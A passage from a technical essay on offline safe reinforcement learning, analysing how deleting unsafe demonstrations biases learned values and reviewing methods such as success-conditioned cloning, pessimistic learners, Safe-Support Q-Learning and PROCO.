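where the expectations and the covariance are over the true next state. The bias is positive when the outcomes that tend to stay safe are also the valuable ones. On the ledge, count the payoff as the value of the next state, so that $V$ is 10 on the far side and 0 at the bottom. Then $\mathbb{E}[h]=0.8$, $\mathbb{E}[V]=8$ and $\mathbb{E}[hV]=8$. The covariance is 8 − 0.8 × 8 = 1.6, and with $\gamma=1$ the bias is 1.6 / 0.8 = 2, which is the gap between 10 and 8.

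This is the error from a single update, and bootstrapping compounds it along the route. If the robot had to cross five such ledges, the route would be worth $10\times0.8^5$, or about 3.3, but the value learned from the filtered data would still be 10. Small risks compound too. With a 0.1% chance of a violation at each step, only about 37% of 1,000-step recordings pass the filter. If the reward comes at the end and a violation forfeits it, the average return of those recordings is about 2.7 times the true value.

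The probability $h$ depends on how the demonstrators behave later, which may differ from what the learner would do. Suppose an action leads to $x$ or $y$ with equal probability. The demonstrators steer carelessly at $x$ and crash half the time, but never crash from $y$. A learner that steers well can earn 10 from $x$ and 6 from $y$, so the action is worth 8. But only a third of the recordings without crashes go through $x$, so the estimate falls to 7.33. The filter undervalues the action because of mistakes the learner wouldn't make.

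A positive budget complicates the formula, because the filter removes a recording only when a violation exceeds the remaining budget. Suppose the budget is 1, a fall uses 1 unit, and half of the robots have already used theirs when they reach the ledge. In 100 attempts there are 80 crossings and 20 falls, and the filter deletes the 10 falls by robots with no budget left. A learner that can't see the remaining budget values the ledge at 800 / 90, or about 8.9. The formula works again if the state includes the remaining budget $b$ and $h(s',b')$ replaces $h(s')$, where $b'$ is the budget left after the step. A learner trained on the filtered data then values the ledge correctly at 8 for robots with their budget intact, but wrongly at 10 for the others.

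### Deterministic transitions

If each action has only one possible next state, $h(s')$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Every state-action pair that remains after filtering keeps its true transition, so Q-learning still gets accurate targets for the recorded actions. The filter only reduces coverage, since it removes a pair entirely if every recording of it ended in a violation.

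Deleting crashes can still change the values learned by regression on returns. In the earlier example of two recordings that meet in front of the obstacle, it raised the state's value from ½ to 1, although nothing there was random. But 1 is a correct value for a policy that always turns aside. In a deterministic world, the survivors' average return from a state is what a perfect clone of them would earn. This isn't true on the ledge, where the 90 survivors averaged 9.44, but their clone averages 8.56 and no policy can average more than 9.

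The transitions also have to be deterministic given what the robot observes. If wet and dry ledges look the same on its camera, the same observation and action will sometimes lead to a crossing and sometimes to a fall, and the bias returns even if the physics are deterministic.

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) note in *Dichotomy of Control* that the standard simulators for robots such as Hopper and HalfCheetah are deterministic, so they had to add noise to study the effects of luck. Tests of filtering in these simulators can therefore reveal little of this bias. A filter's success there is weak evidence that a value learner could use filtered data safely where chance affects the outcome, such as on a slippery floor.

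### When violations pay well

The bias reverses if violations earn more than safe outcomes. Suppose a robot that slips off the ledge lands near the goal and collects 15. The short route's true value is then 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 15 = 11, while the estimate from the filtered data is still 10. The covariance is now negative and the bias is −1.

This underestimate doesn't make the robot safe, because both 10 and 11 are higher than the long route's 9. In the original example, the full data led to the safe choice only because a fall forfeited the reward. In many DSRL tasks the highest recorded reward rises with cost, so an accurate task value can favour the dangerous action more strongly than one learned from filtered data. The learner then needs to estimate the danger separately.

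Under a hard constraint, filtered data can't provide that estimate because the cost value becomes zero everywhere. A Lagrangian multiplier won't help, since any multiple of zero is zero.

### The same bias in hindsight learning

Researchers first studied this kind of bias in agents that learn to reach many goals. A popular method, hindsight experience replay, relabels failed attempts with the goals they actually reached. If a robot aims for the door but ends up at the window, the method also trains on the recording as if the window had been the goal. The relabelled data therefore contain only attempts that reached their goal.

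*Universal Value Density Estimation for Imitation Learning and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces the resulting bias to the method choosing goals after seeing the outcome. This is equivalent to changing the transition law so that actions are more likely to lead to the goal, so the agent underestimates its chance of failure. *USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) calls this survivorship bias and derives a formula for it. The formula has the same form as the filtered law above, with the probability of later reaching the goal in place of $h$.

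Schramm and colleagues illustrate the bias with a grid in which a short path crosses a square that has a 75% chance of stopping the robot. A longer path avoids the risk and has a higher expected reward. Ordinary Q-learning finds the longer path, but with hindsight relabelling the robot learns to take the short one, so it reaches the goal less often and collects less reward.

Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, prove that the error can be extreme. They add an action that sends the agent to a random place and freezes it there. In hindsight, wherever the agent lands counts as its goal, so every jump counts as a success and the agent learns to jump every time, whatever its actual goal. They prove that the method overestimates this action in every state where the agent can still move. They also prove that the bias disappears if transitions are deterministic and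 every goal is reachable, which matches the cancellation of $h$ above.

Unlike hindsight relabelling, a safety filter applies one fixed criterion to every recording. So although the hindsight results are good evidence for the mechanism, designers can't use them to predict how large the error will be after filtering for safety.

### Why a clone can still improve

The filter helps a clone, which learns how often the demonstrators took each action. It removes ten of the 50 short trips and none of the long ones, so the clone takes the short route less often. But the value estimate is an average return, which doesn't depend on how many trips remain, so after filtering it no longer reflects the ten falls.

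Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, derive what such a clone learns. With $\pi_0$ for the behaviour policy and $Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)$ for the probability that an episode ends safely after action $a$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\pi_+(a\mid s) = \pi_0(a\mid s)\,\frac{Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)}{V_{\text{safe}}(s)},$$

where $V_{\text{safe}}(s)$ is the average of $Q_{\text{safe}}$ over the actions of $\pi_0$. The short route's probability becomes 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.9, or 44.4%, as in the table.

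Eysenbach and colleagues prove that this reweighting improves the policy when there is a single desired outcome. Their title refers to agents with several tasks, where the method also averages over demonstrators with different aims. In one of their examples, the loss from averaging exceeds the gain from reweighting, and the reward falls by about 13%. A filter that selects recordings only by whether they were safe has a single desired outcome, so this objection doesn't apply to its effect on safety.

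The designers' remedy for several tasks depends on the unfiltered recordings, which contain the information about danger. They train a second clone on all the data and divide the first clone's action probabilities by the second's. On the ledge, this gives 0.444 / 0.5 = 0.89 for the short route and 0.556 / 0.5 = 1.11 for the long one. The first number divided by the second is 0.8, which is exactly how safe the short route is compared with the long one.

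### The 2026 theorem

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) calculates exactly how much such a clone improves. The theorem assumes that every episode ends in success or failure and that the behaviour policy depends only on the current state, which may include the history. It also assumes that success is possible from every state before the end, and that the new policy $\pi_+$ matches the action frequencies in successful recordings exactly, without errors from limited data or an imperfect network.

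Under these conditions, $\pi_+$ solves a trust-region problem, which means that it makes the largest estimated improvement available within a limited distance of the old policy:

$$\max_\pi \sum_s d_0(s)\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[A_0(s,a)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_s d_+(s)\,\chi^2\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid s)\big) \le \sum_s d_+(s)\,I(s).$$

Here $A_0(s,a)$ is how much action $a$ raises the chance of success above the behaviour policy's average. The weights $d_0(s)$ and $d_+(s)$ are the expected numbers of visits to $s$ in all recordings and in successful ones. The distance $\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_0)=\sum_a(\pi-\pi_0)^2/\pi_0$ is large when $\pi$ gives a high probability to an action that was rare in the data. The limit depends on the "action-influence" $I(s)$, which is the variance of the success probability across actions divided by the square of its mean.

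Russo also proves that three quantities are equal at every state: the relative gain from using $\pi_+$ to choose one action, the distance moved, and the action-influence. The chance of success from any state then rises by at least this proportion.

If success means staying safe, the success probabilities on the two routes are 0.8 and 1, with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The action-influence is $(0.1/0.9)^2$, or about 0.0123. The chance of staying safe should therefore rise from 0.9 to 0.9 × 1.0123 = 0.911, consistent with the clone's violation rate of 8.9%. Always taking the long route would raise it to 1, so the clone closes only a ninth of the gap between 0.9 and 1.

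Exact success conditioning thus never lowers the chance of success, but it may barely raise it. Real clones aren't exact, and Russo bounds the effect of their errors. If the clone's prediction loss on successful recordings exceeds the best possible loss by $\Delta$, its chance of success can differ from that of $\pi_+$ by at most $\sqrt{M\Delta/2}$. The factor $M$ measures how much more often the successful recordings visit some state than $\pi_+$ does, and it equals 1 for deterministic transitions. Even with $M=1$, a prediction loss only 0.02 above the best allows a difference of 0.1, which could turn the gain of 0.011 into a large drop in the chance of success.

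The condition that success is always possible also excludes infeasible states, from which success is impossible. The filter removes every recording that passes through one, so the clone has no examples to imitate there.

The theorem concerns the chance of staying safe, and reward can move either way. Russo covers this case by treating the filter's criterion as a proxy for the true objective. For a single decision, the clone's average reward changes by

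$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{a\sim\pi_0}\big(Q_r(s,a),\,Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)\big)}{V_{\text{safe}}(s)}.$$

On the original ledge, the reward rises by 0.05 / 0.9, from 8.5 to 8.56. If a fall gives a reward of 15, the riskier route also yields more reward, so the covariance is negative and the reward falls from 10 to 9.89.

This covariance is across different actions, while the covariance behind the value bias is across the possible next states after a single action. Selecting safe outcomes improves a clone if safer actions also earn more, and it biases a value estimate if chance after an action affects both safety and reward. Both conditions hold on the ledge, so the same 90 recordings improve the clone and mislead the greedy learner.

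### Repeating the selection

The clone's gain is small, but repeated filtering would produce a safe policy in the limit. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that the policies converge in value to the best policy that uses only actions the original behaviour policy took. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, well-defined values for every policy and a positive starting value in every state.

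For a single decision, the number of rounds needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best value grows only as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. For longer problems with discounting, the bound on the number of rounds is a power of $1/\varepsilon$ whose exponent can be arbitrarily large. Brun and Sun see this slow convergence partly as a strength, because the policy never changes abruptly.

On the ledge, each round multiplies the odds of taking the short route by 0.8. The violation rate falls to 4.9% after five rounds and below 1% after fourteen. But each round uses the latest policy's success probabilities, which normally means running the robot again. With 100 episodes per round, counting the original recordings as the first, the robot would fall about 63 times over those fourteen rounds. Filtering the same fixed dataset again would change nothing, since its unsafe recordings are already gone. A greedy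 learner with accurate values from all 100 original recordings would choose the long route immediately.

### Selecting for reward as well

Filtering for safety and then for high reward can undo the clone's gain. Certified Safety Curation allows designers to discard the lower-reward half of a certified selection. If they did this with the 90 safe recordings, they would keep all 40 short trips and only five long ones. The clone would then take the short route 89% of the time and fall in 17.8% of episodes, compared with 10% for the demonstrators. A certificate about the composition of the 90 recordings would not reveal the added risk, because all of them were safe.

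Keeping the unsafe recordings doesn't prevent this if the policy takes a desired outcome as input. Suppose the designers train an ideal Constrained Decision Transformer on all 100 recordings and ask for a reward of 10 at zero cost. Only the short route produced that result, so the policy takes it every time and falls in 20% of episodes. If they ask for a reward of 9 instead, it takes the long route.

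Yang and colleagues give a more extreme example without a safety constraint. One action gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing, while another always gives 10. A policy conditioned on a reward of 100 chooses the first action and receives an average reward of 1.

However, selecting for reward isn't always harmful. Russo considers 100 options, of which 99 each give widely varying rewards averaging 0.5 and one reliably gives about 0.9. Keeping only results above a moderately high threshold favours the reliable option and works better than weighting results in proportion to their reward. At very high thresholds, the selection favours the variable options instead, and the new policy does worse than the old one.

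### Correcting the bias

The most direct remedy is to estimate values from every outcome and use the safety filter only when training the policy. For example, the designers could clone the 90 safe recordings, weighting each by $\exp(4Q)$. With values of 8 and 9 from the full data, the clone takes the short route 1.4% of the time and falls in about 0.3% of episodes. With the filtered values of 10 and 9, the same weighting makes it take the short route 98% of the time.

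This needs a value for each action, because a single value per state would still average over demonstrators with different aims. It also needs a separate cost value if violations earn high rewards. The policy still gets no examples of how to act in dangerous states. FISOR keeps such examples, because it excludes actions based on their estimated danger rather than on how each recording ended.

Another option is to keep the violations but treat each one as the end of the episode, with a penalty $p$ in place of any reward it earned. The short route is then worth $8-0.2p$, even if the fall originally earned a reward of 15. This needs only one value function, but the designers have to choose the penalty. If a successful crossing earned 14, the penalty would have to exceed 11 to make the long route preferable. With that same reward and a 1% chance of falling, it would have to exceed 486. A fixed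 penalty lets a large enough expected reward outweigh the risk of a violation, like a Lagrangian multiplier that never adjusts, so it doesn't enforce a hard constraint by itself.

The penalty also matters when the ordinary reward is negative. With LS3's reward of −1 per step, ending the episode at a crash without a penalty would give an early crash a higher return than a longer safe run. LS3 avoids this by freezing the agent instead of ending the episode. With a positive budget, the penalty should apply only once the budget runs out, so the state has to include the remaining budget.

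Violations must also appear in the data as often as they actually follow each action. If the designers add 30 clips of falls from an archive that keeps only accidents, the same selection bias lowers the estimate instead of raising it. The short route then has 40 crossings and 40 falls, and its estimated value drops to 5.

Yang and colleagues propose conditioning only on what the agent controls. Their method assigns each whole recording a label $z$, and the policy learns to imitate the actions associated with each label. The label may describe what the agent did, but it must contain no information about luck. Formally, $z$ must have zero mutual information with the next reward and the next state, given the history and the current action. In the ledge example, the label can record that the agent took the short route, but not that it crossed safely.

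The method then estimates the average return for each label, 8 and 9 in this example, and runs the policy with the label that has the highest estimate. Yang and colleagues prove that the policy achieves the estimated return if training is perfect and the transitions in the data match those of the environment. Filtering by outcome violates the second condition, so the method has to start from the full data.

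One test of the new method was a choice between two options, where the better one succeeds with probability $1-p$ but the demonstrators choose it only with probability $p$. At $p=0.1$, each option supplies half of the successes, so a policy that imitates only the successful demonstrations picks each option half the time. The new method came close to always picking the better one. It also did well on a simulated frozen lake where the agent often slips sideways, especially when the demonstrations were poor. These tests measured reward, not safety violations. The method also can't combine parts of different recordings.

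LS3's exclusion of staged crashes is a simple case of the same principle. The designers choose the controller before the episode starts, so leaving out one controller's recordings doesn't select for lucky outcomes.

If the data have already been filtered, the designers can try to weight each surviving transition by $\mathbb{E}[h]/h(s')$. This cancels the distortion, at least for next states that still appear. On the ledge, every crossing gets a weight of 0.8, and 0.8 × 10 gives the correct value of 8. This works only because a fall is worth 0. If a fall were worth 15 or −20, the designers could not learn that from the crossings, however they weighted them.

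Schramm and colleagues face the same problem in hindsight learning, where some outcomes would need an infinite weight. They solve it by mixing in samples that don't depend on the outcome. In the ledge example, an equal mixture of filtered and unfiltered transitions would contain 10% falls, and giving the falls a weight of 2 would restore them to 20%. But large weights make training noisy, so Schramm and colleagues cap them, and a cap of about 1.3 worked best. With that cap, the falls would count as only 13%, so some of the bias would remain.

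Reweighting also requires an estimate of $h$, which has to come from the deleted recordings or at least a count of them. If the designers noted that ten of the 50 short trips ended in a fall, they can still recover the 0.8. Without that note, the 90 remaining recordings look the same as if the ledge were perfectly safe and the demonstrators had crossed it 40 times.

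## What can be learned about danger from data without violations

On the ledge, the risky action stays in the filtered data because most attempts succeed. Dangerous actions that always fail disappear completely. If every robot that drove straight at the obstacle hit it, deleting the crashes also deletes every example of driving at it, and the learner has to estimate the value of that action without any data on it.

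This could go wrong or turn out well. A value network trained on the safe trips may extrapolate and rate driving straight on highly, because that direction leads towards the goal. A pessimistic learner may avoid the action simply because it is unfamiliar. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a standard pessimistic update,

$$\hat Q(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\hat V(s')\big] - \Gamma(s,a),$$

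where the penalty $\Gamma$ is small for actions that the data cover well. Suppose the penalty is $1/\sqrt{n}$ for an action with $n$ recordings, and an untried action counts as tried once. If the network values turning aside at 1.0 and driving on at 1.3, 50 recordings of turning aside leave it at 0.86, while driving on falls to 0.3. The robot turns aside, although it has learned nothing about the obstacle.

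*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that a pessimistic learner can compete with any policy that the data cover well, even if coverage of other policies is poor. So in theory, the designers might lose little by deleting the crashes if the safe trips cover a good route.

### The survival instinct

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found that pessimism can produce safe behaviour even when the rewards are wrong. They trained ATAC, a pessimistic algorithm, on recordings of Hopper, a one-legged robot, after replacing the rewards with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards multiplied by −1. The resulting policies often performed much better than both the recorded behaviour and a policy trained to imitate it. They also kept the robot upright for longer, although none of these rewards encouraged that.

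The explanation is that Hopper's episodes stop when it falls, so the data contain no continuation from the states just before a fall. A pessimistic learner assumes the worst about anything beyond the data and therefore prefers states from which the recordings continue. Li and colleagues call this the survival instinct. It requires looking ahead, which a clone doesn't do, so a clone can copy one familiar action after another and still reach a state from which no recording continues.

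The example of the cart rolling towards a wall shows how pessimism can reveal danger without cost labels. Suppose the designers delete only the last step of the crash recording, in which the cart hits the wall. The recording now stops 0.625 m from the wall, where the data contain no action, so a pessimistic learner gives that state a very low value. The updates carry this low value back to braking at 1.5 m and to coasting at 2.5 m. Braking at 2.5 m keeps a normal value because the other recording continues from there to a safe stop. The learner thus finds the same boundary that the feasibility update found with the crash included. This works only if the learner treats the safe stop as a state where the cart can stay indefinitely. Otherwise, the end of that recording would also get a very low value.

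### The conditions of the theorem

Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves a constrained problem that nobody gave it:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \tilde r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbb 1\big(\mu(s_t,a_t)=0\big)\Big] \le 0.$$

Here $\tilde r$ is the reward in the data, which may be wrong, and $\mu(s,a)$ is the share of the data in which the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Every step outside the data has a cost of 1, and the budget is zero.

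For the policy to also do the task well, the data must cover everything the best policy would do and have a "positive bias". This means that any policy that stays within the data and is close to the best under the wrong reward is also close to the best under the true one. Recordings of a perfect demonstrator have this property for every reward, because a policy can stay within them only by doing what the demonstrator did.

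If the data contain only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within them, the learned policy visits only safe states with high probability, whatever the reward. However, this guarantee gives little weight to late failures, because it bounds the average of $\gamma^T$, where $T$ is the step at which the agent first leaves the states in the data. With $\gamma=0.99$, this average is only about 0.05 for a robot that always leaves them at step 300.

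Li and colleagues say that designers can easily get safe data by removing unsafe states afterwards. How they remove them matters, because the theorem also assumes that next states appear in the data as often as they really occur. On the ledge, the designers could keep the recording of each fall up to the landing and delete only what happened at the bottom. The short route would then have a 20% chance of leading out of the data, and a sufficiently pessimistic learner would take the long route. Deleting the ten recordings entirely would remove the evidence of this risk.

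### The survival experiments

Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms on 15 datasets from D4RL, a benchmark that includes Hopper, and on 15 robot-arm tasks. The results with wrong rewards depended strongly on the data. ATAC and PSPI, the two algorithms with proofs of pessimism, did well on Hopper and Walker2d datasets in which longer recordings also had higher rewards. On HalfCheetah, where every recording has the same length, agents trained with wrong rewards mostly did no better than cloning. Wrong rewards also did more harm when the recordings came from many different policies, because the agents had more ways to stay within the data.

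This last result supports filtering out unsafe demonstrations when the learner has no cost labels, because crash recordings would widen the range of behavior that counts as within the data.

Li and colleagues tested safety directly in SafetyGymnasium by deleting every step with a nonzero cost and training ATAC and PSPI on the rest, without changing the algorithms. These agents performed about as well as the best specialised safe method on each task, even though the specialised methods were given all the data and the cost limit. The agents generally had low costs except on the circle tasks, where other methods also did poorly. Li and colleagues call these results preliminary, but they are good evidence that a value learner can avoid danger without violations in its training data.

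### Safe-Support Q-Learning

Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, start from a stricter requirement: the agent should never visit an unsafe state, even during training. Their method needs a behaviour policy that stays among safe states but varies its actions enough to show which of them work best. This policy can be a hand-written controller or a clone of safe recordings. The Q-function then learns from the target

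$$y = r + \gamma\,\lambda \ln \sum_{a'} \tilde\pi_b(a'\mid s')\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q(s',a')}{\lambda}\Big).$$

Here $\tilde\pi_b$ is the behaviour policy with a small probability added to every action. The target equals the maximum, over all policies, of the expected value from the next state minus $\lambda$ times the policy's Kullback–Leibler divergence from $\tilde\pi_b$.

Suppose the behaviour policy almost always turns aside at the obstacle, and $\tilde\pi_b$ assigns a probability of 1% to driving on. The network correctly values turning aside at 5 but overestimates the value of driving on as 8. Ordinary Q-learning would use 8 as the value of the next state. With $\lambda=1$, the new target uses $\ln(0.99e^5+0.01e^8)$, or about 5.17, which removes most of the error before it can spread to earlier states.

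This protection is limited, however, because the penalty for always taking an action that has probability $p$ under $\tilde\pi_b$ is only $\lambda\ln(1/p)$, or 4.6 in this example. The final policy multiplies each action's probability under $\tilde\pi_b$ by $\exp(Q/\lambda)$ and rescales the results, so it still drives at the obstacle 17% of the time. If the network overestimated the value of driving on as 12, the policy would choose it 92% of the time. A larger $\lambda$ would reduce this risk but leave less room to improve on the behaviour policy. The penalty also depends only on how common an action is, so it discourages a rare harmless action as much as an equally rare dangerous one.

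### FrozenLake and CartPole

In FrozenLake, an agent must cross a 4×4 grid without falling into holes to reach a goal that gives a reward of 1. Lim and colleagues compared their method with ordinary Q-learning on data from the same safe behaviour policy. Both learned policies that reached the goal more often than the behaviour policy, and the new method learned faster and more consistently. The researchers report that ordinary Q-learning overestimated values near the holes, whereas their method's values were lower there and rose smoothly along safe routes to the goal.

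The meaning of this result depends on whether the ice was slippery, which Lim and colleagues don't say. By default it is, and the agent moves in the chosen direction only a third of the time. On the standard map, no policy that can reach the goal on slippery ice is certain to avoid the holes. Lim and colleagues gave actions leading into holes a probability of zero and report that the agents never visited unsafe states in training, so they probably turned slipping off.

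If so, the high values near the holes may not be errors. On solid ice, a square beside a hole is as good as any other square at the same distance from the goal, as long as the agent doesn't step into the hole. Falling in has no penalty, so the true value of that step is zero, which is also the starting value that an untried step keeps in the table. Extrapolation therefore can't explain the difference between the methods. Lim and colleagues compare the two sets of values with each other rather than with the true ones. If the ice was slippery, deleting the falls would have made a safe crossing look more likely than it was, and ordinary Q-learning could have overestimated the values near the holes. The new method's penalty wouldn't correct those odds either.

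CartPole is a better test of extrapolation because the learning there uses neural networks. The agent has to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 500 steps. An episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12°, and Lim and colleagues counted anything beyond 9° as unsafe. With only two actions, left and right, their method reached the best possible score, while most of the established offline methods failed or were unstable. Their method also learned reliably with continuous forces when the behaviour policy came from a hand-written controller. In these tests, its value estimates were close to the returns its policies earned.

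The method scored poorly with continuous forces and a behaviour policy cloned from safe recordings. Its value estimates no longer matched the returns, and some established methods did better. Lim and colleagues attribute this to errors in the cloned policy. This case is the most relevant to a robot with a fixed set of safe recordings, because its designers also have to estimate which actions the data support.

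CartPole's reward also makes safety easier to learn. The agent earns 1 for every step on which the pole stays up, so keeping it upright is both the task and the safe behavior. Safety is harder to learn in tasks where the dangerous route earns more reward.

### PROCO's simulated violations

Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, argue that safe data alone are often not enough. In their example, a robot's operators intervene whenever it nears a collision. Every recorded state is safe, but some of the last ones are infeasible, and the robot would have crashed without the intervention. FISOR can't recognise these states as infeasible because every label in the data is negative.

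The PROCO method combines a written description of the constraint with simulated violations. A large language model first reads descriptions of the task, the sensors and the constraint, and writes a short program that labels states as safe or unsafe. The prompt specifies a rule slightly stricter than the real one. PROCO then checks the program on recorded data. The program must catch every unsafe step in a sample of up to 100, and should label 10% to 30% of the safe data as unsafe. If it fails, the language model receives the figures and writes another, up to ten times. In one task, the robot had to stay more than 0.3 m from hazards. The first program used a threshold of 0.3 m for hazards and labelled 2% of the safe data as unsafe. The second used 0.6 m and labelled 40%, so the third used 0.45 m.

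PROCO also trains seven networks to predict the next state and keeps the five most accurate. It starts from recorded states, adds a little noise to the current policy's actions and simulates one step. It keeps only the simulated steps that lead to a violation, and uses them with the recordings to learn FISOR's feasibility value. When the networks' predictions for a simulated step differ, the update uses the most dangerous one. PROCO learns the task value and takes the policy's cloning examples only from the recordings, because errors in the simulation could spoil them.

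The stricter rule helps because PROCO simulates only one step. A cart that starts 1.5 m from the wall is 0.625 m away after one step of full braking, so it hasn't hit the wall yet. If the program counts anything within 0.7 m of the wall as unsafe, that step reveals the danger. But the rule also labels a cart parked safely half a metre from the wall as unsafe, which is likely to reduce reward.

### PROCO's results

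Xue and colleagues removed the unsafe data from 17 SafetyGymnasium tasks and trained several methods on what remained. They divided costs by 10 and counted results of 1 or less as safe. CAPS, the only new method in the table, learns several possible actions for each state and chooses one that fits the cost limit.

| Method | Safe data alone (reward / cost) | Safe tasks | With PROCO (reward / cost) | Safe tasks |
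|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour clone | 0.36 / 4.44 | 0 | not tested | |
| Constrained Decision Transformer | 0.57 / 7.84 | 1 | not tested | |
| CPQ | 0.39 / 17.58 | 1 | 0.09 / 4.33 | 4 |
| LSPC | 0.38 / 6.99 | 2 | 0.19 / 1.44 | 8 |
| CAPS | 0.38 / 4.96 | 1 | 0.11 / 0.69 | 12 |
| FISOR | 0.50 / 10.70 | 0 | 0.14 / 0.60 | 15 |

FISOR met its limits on all 26 tasks in its original tests with mixed data, but on none of these 17 tasks, where the data contained no violations. This is strong evidence that a method built to learn from violations can fail badly when trained without them. PROCO fixed most of the safety problem, but average reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14 and was close to zero on the button tasks.

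The clone's average cost of about 44 per episode is surprisingly high for a policy trained only on safe data. Xue and colleagues apparently removed the unsafe steps but kept the steps leading up to them. Haroon and Fleming saw similar failures when they removed only the unsafe segments of trajectories, so the clone's result is not good evidence against removing entire unsafe trajectories.

The ablations used PROCO with FISOR and averaged over the same tasks.

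| Version | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| No simulated steps, only new labels for the recordings | 0.19 | 1.27 |
| No new labels for the recordings | 0.17 | 1.01 |
| No noise in the simulated actions | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| No request for a stricter rule | 0.17 | 1.51 |
| No checks on the written program | 0.15 | 1.45 |
| Simulated data also train the task value and policy | 0.05 | 0.58 |
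| Two simulated steps | 0.07 | 0.87 |
| Five simulated steps | 0.15 | 4.41 |

The written program made the biggest difference. Even without simulation, relabelling the recordings with it cut FISOR's cost from 10.70 to 1.27. Much of the information about danger that PROCO uses therefore comes from outside the data, from a person who could describe the hazard and sensors that could detect it. The program can't help if the robot's observations don't reveal the violation, and Xue and colleagues don't apply it to camera images.

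The choice of language model mattered less. GPT o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave average costs of 0.60 and 0.61, while DeepSeek R1 gave 0.97. Longer simulations did the most harm on the navigation tasks, where the dynamics were hard to predict. When simulations ran for five steps, the policies still met the limit on all five tasks that restrict speed.

### Assumptions about model error

Under PROCO's first guarantee, every infeasible state gets a positive feasibility value, which marks it as dangerous. The guarantee holds if a violation always follows within a fixed number of steps, $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, and the true next state is always among the networks' predictions. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that the last condition is rarely met.

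Their second guarantee allows errors. If $\delta$ bounds the error of each prediction, the feasibility value of an infeasible state is at least

$$(1-\gamma^t)\,h_{\min} + \gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}[h(s_t)] - \gamma^t\,tK\delta,$$

where $t$ is the number of steps to the expected violation, $h_{\min}$ is the label for safe states, and $K$ measures how much a change in the predicted states can change the expected label. With FISOR's labels of −1 and 25, $K$ is 26. If $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta=0.2$ and a violation is certain, the bound is 19.6 for a violation one step away but −1.0 for one five steps away. This explains why PROCO uses short simulations and a strict rule.

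The second guarantee is also too optimistic as stated. It measures prediction errors by Kullback–Leibler divergence, but relies on a divergence of $\delta$ changing the probability of an outcome by at most $\delta$. Two coins that land heads 50% and 60% of the time have a divergence of only 0.02, but their probabilities of heads differ by 0.1.

A third result, which needs no assumption about model error, shows that adding PROCO can't stop the feasibility value from detecting a danger that the original method detected. Xue and colleagues conclude that PROCO won't make a policy less safe, but their own results show that a policy can become less safe even when its value function is more cautious. On Walker2d, adding PROCO raised LSPC's cost from 0.00 to 2.08 and CAPS's from 0.39 to 2.83.

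### When avoiding unfamiliar actions works

Li et al. and Xue et al. both removed unsafe data from SafetyGymnasium but reached nearly opposite conclusions. Differences in their learning methods may explain much of this disagreement. FISOR, LSPC and CAPS choose among recorded actions but don't check whether the recordings continue afterwards, so they can choose an action that leads out of the data. ATAC and PSPI, which Xue et al. didn't test, carry the penalty for leaving the data back to earlier steps.

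This can't be the whole explanation, because CPQ also assigns high costs to unsupported actions and carries those costs backwards, yet it had the highest average cost of all on safe data. CPQ was unreliable on mixed data too, so its failure may be due more to its detector for unsupported actions than to pessimism in general. Testing ATAC and PSPI on the datasets that Xue and colleagues used would help settle the question.

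Even a good pessimistic learner needs data that show a safe way to continue from its current state. Suppose someone bumps the robot and it ends up close to the obstacle, where no safe recording ever went. Every action there is unfamiliar and gets the same penalty, so the robot's choice depends on the network's extrapolated values, which could easily be highest for driving straight at the goal. The survival theorem assumes that some safe policy can stay within the data from the start, so it does not apply once the robot is outside them.

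A danger model trained on violations, or on a description of them, can rank unfamiliar actions by risk. The ranking may be wrong, but the model has some relevant information to extrapolate from.

### Missing and discarded violations

A dataset may contain no violations because collecting them would cause harm. A hospital, for example, can't give patients dangerous doses to show a learner where the danger begins. The learner's designers have to rely on pessimism, a written rule or a simulation, and may reasonably accept the lower rewards that PROCO earned. Deleting existing crash recordings prevents no harm, because the crashes have already happened.

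Why the violations are missing also affects what the remaining data show. If careful demonstrators never cross the wet ledge, the short route is unfamiliar and a pessimistic learner avoids it. If the demonstrators cross it and the designers delete the falls, the route is familiar to the same learner and always succeeds in the data. If a supervisor stops each robot just before it slips, the recordings end early at the dangerous places. Designers who record these interventions can label them as near-violations, which provides evidence about danger without any falls.

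Xue and colleagues motivate PROCO with settings where collecting violations would be unsafe, but they tested it on data from which they had deleted the violations. This let them compare PROCO with FISOR trained on the full data. On a task where a four-legged robot must circle without crossing two boundaries, PROCO performed about as well as that version of FISOR and had no violations. Across the 17 tasks, FISOR still had an average cost of about 7 after 10% of the unsafe data were restored, while PROCO's was about 0.75. When all the unsafe data were restored, adding PROCO still improved safety but reduced reward, so it was no longer clearly worthwhile.

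A small number of violations may be too few to train a danger model but still enough to test one. Safe recordings can show that a model raises too many false alarms, but not how many real dangers it misses. Designers who train only on safe data can still keep recordings of violations for this test.
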